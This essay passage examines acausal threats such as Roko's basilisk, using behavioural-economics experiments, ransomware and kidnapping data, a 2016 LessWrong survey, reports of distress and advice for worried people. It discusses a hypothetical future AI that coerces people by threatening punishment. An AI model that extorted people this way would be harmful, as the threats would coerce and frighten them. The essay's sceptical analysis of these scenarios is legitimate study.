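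This would matter for Carol, who saw Ann and Bob comply in the earlier example. Suppose the threat was at first equally likely to be real or empty, and she receives a reassuring hint that is right 60% of the time. The odds are then only 8 to 7 that her hint is wrong. She should comply if wrongly complying and wrongly refusing are equally bad, but the average participant would have trusted the hint and refused. If everyone trusted their own hints to this extent, and everyone knew it, the first three people would all have to comply before the fourth ignored a reassuring hint. Cascades would therefore start later and rest on more evidence, since the odds against the fourth person's hint would be 2.25 to 1.

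The exact figure is open to dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker estimated some probabilities from the data even though the participants knew their true values. They show that this could make his test classify people as irrational when they were not.

Targets may also hear only about the people who complied. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, studies a similar situation. Participants decided in turn whether to invest, without knowing their place in the order. Each received a private signal and learned how many earlier participants had invested, but not how many had declined.

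In theory, people in this game should sometimes ignore their signal and invest, but never ignore it and decline. Participants did sometimes ignore their signal and invest, though less often than predicted, but they also sometimes ignored it and declined. So seeing only the people who had invested didn't lead everyone else to invest.

This is mildly reassuring, but in Anderson and Holt's game a wrong guess was equally bad whichever urn was the right one. In the numerical example, a target who wrongly refuses loses 95 more than if she had complied, while one who wrongly complies loses only 5. Even someone who trusts her own judgement might follow a crowd to avoid the larger loss. The participants could also learn which urn was the right one, and would have found out how reliable other people's guesses were, whereas nobody can check the guesses of people who comply with an acausal threat.

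### Punishing early to frighten the rest

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had people play the chain store game. One participant played the monopolist for eight periods and faced a different rival in each. If the rival entered the market, a "weak" monopolist earned more that period by sharing it, while a "strong" one earned more by fighting.

By Selten's argument, a monopolist known to be weak should never fight. In the experiment, weak monopolists often fought every rival who entered in the early periods. They did so when the experimenters had included some strong monopolists, roughly as Kreps and Wilson's theory of reputation predicts, but also when there were no strong monopolists.

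Perhaps the rivals suspected that some people would fight out of spite or stubbornness, so that even a weak monopolist had a reputation to protect. This would fit the spirit of Kreps and Wilson's theory, in which a small doubt is enough to make a reputation worth protecting. However, *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* rejects several of that theory's specific predictions and also finds important departures from more general versions of it. The experiment therefore supports the broad idea that people punish early to deter others, but gives less support to exact figures like those in the earlier table of targets.

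A price war is visible, unlike the punishment in an acausal threat. The monopolists' behaviour is therefore good evidence that a threatener might make examples of people while others are watching, but not that it would punish people in secret.

### Whether victims resist together

*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, 2015) describes an experiment on how people resist a leader who tries to divide them. The leader decides whether to take money from one subordinate, the victim, and share it with another, the beneficiary. The leader fails only if both subordinates resist, so the victim needs help from the beneficiary, whom the leader has bribed not to resist.

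The subordinates successfully resisted together 15% of the time when they could send each other only restricted messages, and 58% of the time when they could write whatever they liked. Playing repeatedly with the same people is much less effective than talking. The beneficiary's stated intentions matter most, because a victim who doesn't expect the beneficiary's support has little reason to resist.

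Real targets often belong to families, firms or movements, and might decide differently as groups. Cason and Mui tested this in a repeated version of the game in which every decision-maker was a group. Groups playing subordinates resisted as often as individuals did, and groups playing leaders exploited them as often as individual leaders did. Communication helped the groups as well.

Talking can also expose subordinates, because a leader who can read their messages uses them to decide whom to exploit. Subordinates write differently when the leader can read their messages. Refusers who organise in public might likewise show a threatener which of them are least committed.

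These results support the suggestion that targets could agree not to help build a punishing AI. People who worry about the same future AI can find one another and talk, and those who expect to be safe might be persuaded to support the rest. Targets in separate universes or simulations cannot talk, so they would have to rely on reasoning alike, which Cason and Mui's experiments do not test. The experiments also involve just two subordinates, and it would be much harder to get agreement among the 834 refusers needed in the numerical example.

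### Kidnapping and no-concession policies

Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, say they will not make concessions to terrorists who kidnap their citizens. Others have paid ransoms, usually while denying it. If refusal deters kidnappers, it should help protect the refusing government's citizens, or at least help make kidnapping less common.

Studies disagree about whether concessions encourage more kidnappings. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in. They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

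Mellon, Bergen and Sterman reached a less encouraging conclusion about refusal in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study of Western hostages for the think tank New America. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. But among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union were freed, compared with 25% of the Americans.

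Both studies could be right. Ransoms may encourage kidnapping in general, while a single country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach, and may learn their nationalities only afterwards. If most other countries pay, taking foreigners remains profitable even if some of them bring no ransom. A country that refuses is then much like a single refuser among many compliers. Its citizens suffer the consequences of refusing, and any reduction in kidnapping also benefits everyone else.

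The records have serious gaps because families and companies have good reasons to keep a kidnapping quiet, particularly if they paid. The known cases therefore probably include too few successful ransoms. The number of kidnappings from each country also depends on how many of its citizens live or travel in dangerous places, which is hard to measure. Finally, a government may adopt a strict policy because its citizens are often kidnapped, which would make refusal look less effective than it is.

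Kidnappers and governments also deal with each other repeatedly. A kidnapper who receives nothing for one hostage can consider this before seizing another, and a government can build a reputation over decades. A person who refuses an acausal threat once has no such record.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is a larger test. Criminals break into an organisation's computers, lock or steal its files, and demand payment. If the victim refuses, the criminals often publish the stolen data on a "leak site", where other victims can see it.

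The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen. Coveware, a company that helps organisations respond to these attacks, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in the first quarter of 2019, compared with 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments also fell by 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024.

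Attacks did not fall in the same way. Chainalysis reports that leak sites listed more victims in 2024 than in any earlier year. Widespread refusal therefore seems to have reduced the criminals' earnings without stopping the attacks.

The numerical example shows how this could happen. When compliance drops from 85% to 23%, the threatener's average profit per target falls by around 90%, from 8.2 to about 0.8, but threatening people remains profitable until fewer than one sixth comply. Real criminals have different costs, and some may respond to lower earnings by attacking more organisations. Each new refusal would then make the crime less profitable overall without making the next victim any safer for the time being.

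Leak sites are also a misleading measure of how many attacks occur, because they mainly list victims who refused to pay. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 organisations, 60% pay, and the criminals list all the others. The site shows 400 names. If only 25% pay the following year, it shows 750 names for the same number of attacks. Part of the increase in listings could therefore come from more victims refusing. Criminals also sometimes list organisations they never successfully attacked.

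Coveware's figures cover only organisations that sought its help, so they leave out those that quietly restored their files from backups and those that paid without telling anyone. The mix of victims may also have changed since 2019. Better backups have made refusing easier for many organisations, so the decline doesn't show that they have become more willing to suffer to protect future victims. The target of an acausal threat has no equivalent of a backup to make refusing harmless if the threat is real.

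Ransomware gangs also learn from experience how many victims pay, and can move to another crime if too few do. An AI that had to choose its policy by predicting the behavior of people who lived before it existed could not learn this way. A rise in refusals would discourage it from adopting a policy of punishment only if it could predict that rise.

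## Who has believed, complied or been harmed: surveys and case reports

Nobody keeps records for acausal threats like the ones that let companies count ransomware payments. The best evidence of how many people have taken an acausal threat seriously is *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), which covers 3,083 people surveyed between 24 March and 1 May that year. The "diaspora" was the wider community that had grown out of LessWrong and spread to other sites. Of those who answered a question about their reading, only 13% regularly read LessWrong itself, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex.

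### What the survey found

The organiser included a whole section on Roko's basilisk because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Between 1,469 and 2,077 people answered each question in this table.

| Question | Answer | People | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know what the thought experiment is? | Yes | 1,521 | 73.2% |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
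| | Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| | No | 1,055 | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes | 29 | 1.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 60 | 3.7% |

The figure of 75 believers may be too high. Eight of them also said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. Others may have been joking, since a few percent of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey. The organiser regretted not including a question to check for this, such as whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Only 36 of the 75 thought arguments of this kind were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, so about half of the apparent believers didn't seem to regard the basilisk as a real threat.

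Some believers may also have hidden their views. Eight people skipped the first basilisk question but answered the question after that section. If all eight accepted the argument, the share of believers would rise to only 5.6%. Others could have lied, but the organiser knew many people in the community and doubted that any of them would call the argument correct.

Most of the worry about the basilisk was brief. Of 1,518 people, 804 said they had spent at least a few seconds worrying about it, and 711 of those (88%) had never worried for longer than an hour. Thirteen had worried for a month or more, including four who had worried for years. The organiser reported that 94% had worried for an hour or less, but mistakenly included people who had never worried at all. Only 331 people said they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, so some of the 804 may have counted time spent merely thinking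 about it.

These respondents chose to take a long survey on a subject that interested them. About 84% were male, their median age was 26, and more than half lived in the United States, so their answers are weak evidence about the general public. They were unusually likely to know the argument, but anyone it had badly frightened might have avoided the survey or left these sites. The answers are ten years old. Powerful AI seems much less remote now, which could make the basilisk more frightening, but no later survey seems to have covered the same questions in similar detail.

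Taken at face value, 5.1% would be 51 of the 1,000 targets in the numerical example. Even if all 51 complied, the threatener would gain only 510 and lose about 1,900 by punishing everyone else. But if the threatener ignored everyone except the 75 believers, it would need only 13 of them to comply to gain more than it lost. The result therefore depends on how many believers actually complied.

### Whether believers gave money

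The survey also asked about donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded to work on safe AI. Roko's AI would have wanted people to fund this kind of work. People who accepted his argument were about twice as likely as others to have donated, but together they reported giving only $6,601, or about $88 each. This was about 5% of all donations in the comparison, roughly in proportion to the group's size.

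Roko's AI wanted all of a donor's disposable income, so $88 was unlikely to satisfy it. The organiser also warned that one person lying about a large donation could distort the totals.

People who had ever worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate to MIRI. The organiser suspected that they worried about AI in general and gave for that reason. The survey didn't establish why anyone had donated, so it can't show whether this is true or identify anyone who gave because of the threat.

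It isn't clear what complying would involve. In an April 2026 post, Horosphere concludes that a rational person influenced by the basilisk would try to speed up AI progress, and suggests that someone who couldn't bring themselves to do this might instead resign from a job in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. But a donor who supported MIRI to please Roko's AI would, if anything, be working against the AI in Horosphere's version. People who comply with one version could be refusing the other, so a target can't count them all as complying with the same threat.

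### How people received Roko's post

Many outsiders nevertheless came to think that LessWrong's users believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* reports that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points in 2010, and that little came of them. The site's page on *Roko's basilisk* also says that users broadly rejected the argument. But Yudkowsky banned the topic for several years, so users had little opportunity to explain this on the site, and outsiders had to reconstruct the story from rumours and parts of the original discussion. In a 2014 article for Slate, the journalist David Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk, but did not say how many believed in it.

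Bensinger also objects to the common claim that people used the argument to raise money. RationalWiki made the claim and other sites repeated it, but he had never seen any of them give an example. Roko's purpose was the opposite. When a commenter said threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger thinks people confused a conditional claim with a recommendation. Someone who says that a certain AI would punish those who didn't help build it may be giving a reason never to build it.

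Bensinger was defending a community he belonged to, but the survey supports him. A year after he wrote, 72% of those who answered rejected the argument outright, and most of the rest thought its conclusions didn't apply. A target who has read that the basilisk terrified LessWrong may therefore be picturing a large group of frightened people who were mostly invented by outsiders.

### Reports of distress

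The idea has seriously upset some people, though. Roko's post mentioned someone who had had nightmares about it, and Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrived who was worried about the basilisk or something similar. That figure doesn't include people who worried without posting.

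Raemon had never seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried. The survey is more encouraging, since 331 people had felt anxious at some point but only 89 were still worrying. Both could be accurate, because people who recover have little reason to tell a moderator like Raemon, and those whose worries pass within an hour may never post.

One commenter on Raemon's post had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months and recognised themselves in the post's description of an anxiety loop. They had spent several days reading about the subject to confront their fears, but felt stuck. Raemon had included Critch's account of acausal norms partly to give worried readers a calmer way to think about it, but the account made this commenter a little more afraid because it suggested that agents could reason about one another without detailed simulations.

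Horosphere treats people like this as evidence that the threat works, but doesn't estimate how many there are or describe anyone who has acted on their fear. Readers gave the post a net score of −8, though some may have downvoted it because they thought it could upset people.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, so far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it." He meant that nobody had given a future AI a real incentive to hurt them, so people may still have lost sleep over the idea. He based this judgement on the obstacles he saw to making such a threat work. He hadn't investigated individual cases, and no investigation could directly confirm or refute the claim while the AI doesn't exist.

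### Why distress is not compliance or punishment

A target complies only if she does what the threatener wants because of the threat. Someone who lies awake thinking about the basilisk but does nothing it wants hasn't complied. If 600 of the 1,000 targets in the numerical example were terrified but did nothing, they would count as refusers, and the threatener would lose 1,200 by punishing them. Someone who donates to AI safety but would have done so without the threat isn't complying either, even if the basilisk frightens her.

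A person who gives away her savings out of fear has suffered a real loss, but she accepted it to avoid being punished, so it counts as compliance rather than punishment. It doesn't show that anyone would have punished her for keeping the money.

People become distressed by thinking about what a future AI might do, and they would feel the same if it were never going to exist. Their distress is therefore not a punishment the AI has inflicted. It also doesn't work as a penalty for refusing, because it affects anyone who takes the threat seriously, and someone who complied might still worry about whether she had done enough.

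### The Zizians

The most serious harm that journalists have connected with the basilisk involves the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the LessWrong community and has been linked by authorities to six deaths. Byron (2025), in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, portrays its members as believing that only they could save the world from the basilisk. The New York Times quoted a blog post by Ziz LaSota, whom authorities describe as the group's apparent leader, saying she had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is evidence that she feared something like the basilisk, but not that the fear led to any of the killings. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, a court report from January 2026, mentions radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and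 AI, but not the basilisk. Prosecutors have charged several people with murder, and some of those cases have not yet gone to trial. In one, the alleged motive was to stop a witness from testifying. The reports also don't describe anyone complying with an acausal threat. LaSota expected the AIs to punish her for trying to save the world, and the group reportedly thought that decision theory required them to resist blackmail.

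### Advice for people who are worried

People frightened of the basilisk naturally look for an argument that finally disproves it, which can feed the anxiety loop Raemon describes. Even a good answer can leave them wondering whether they understood it properly, and looking for another keeps their attention on the threat.

The search is even harder to finish for someone who imagines an extreme punishment, because a 0.1% risk will still seem too high to her. She will want near-certainty about minds that don't exist yet, and no argument can provide that. Not finding it doesn't mean that she has missed something or that the threat is real.

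Raemon suggests that people who have been very distressed for more than a week consider why they are still thinking about the subject. They may be responding sensibly to an important question, the fear may have started to sustain itself, or they may have been anxious about something else and attached that anxiety to the basilisk. Raemon admits that it is hard for the person affected to tell these apart. The survey gives some support to the last explanation, since people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk.

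Raemon's practical suggestions are mostly ordinary ones:

- Find something else interesting to think about, so that the worry can wind down.
- Get enough sleep, food, exercise and company. Someone who finds exercise difficult could start with a ten-minute walk.
- Ask a friend for one or two conversations, preferably in person or by video, with the aim of understanding the problem well enough to move on. A clear limit may make it easier for a sceptical friend to agree.
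- Talk to a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy.
- If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. Raemon's offhand guess is that one of these needs medical treatment in over 30% of cases that last longer than a month.

Raemon calls these suggestions first guesses, but most are worth trying whatever someone believes about acausal threats. One commenter adds that a therapist can help with the anxiety without understanding acausal trade.

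Another commenter expected frightened readers to resent being told to move on without an argument that settles the question, and Raemon made the post's opening less opinionated. Raemon accepts that some research on acausal trade is worthwhile, but doubts that people who are currently distressed should aim to contribute to it, and compares their situation to wanting to text a former partner at two in the morning. Getting in touch isn't always a bad idea, but it's probably better to wait until the urge has faded. Someone interested in the philosophy can likewise come back to it once it no longer frightens them.
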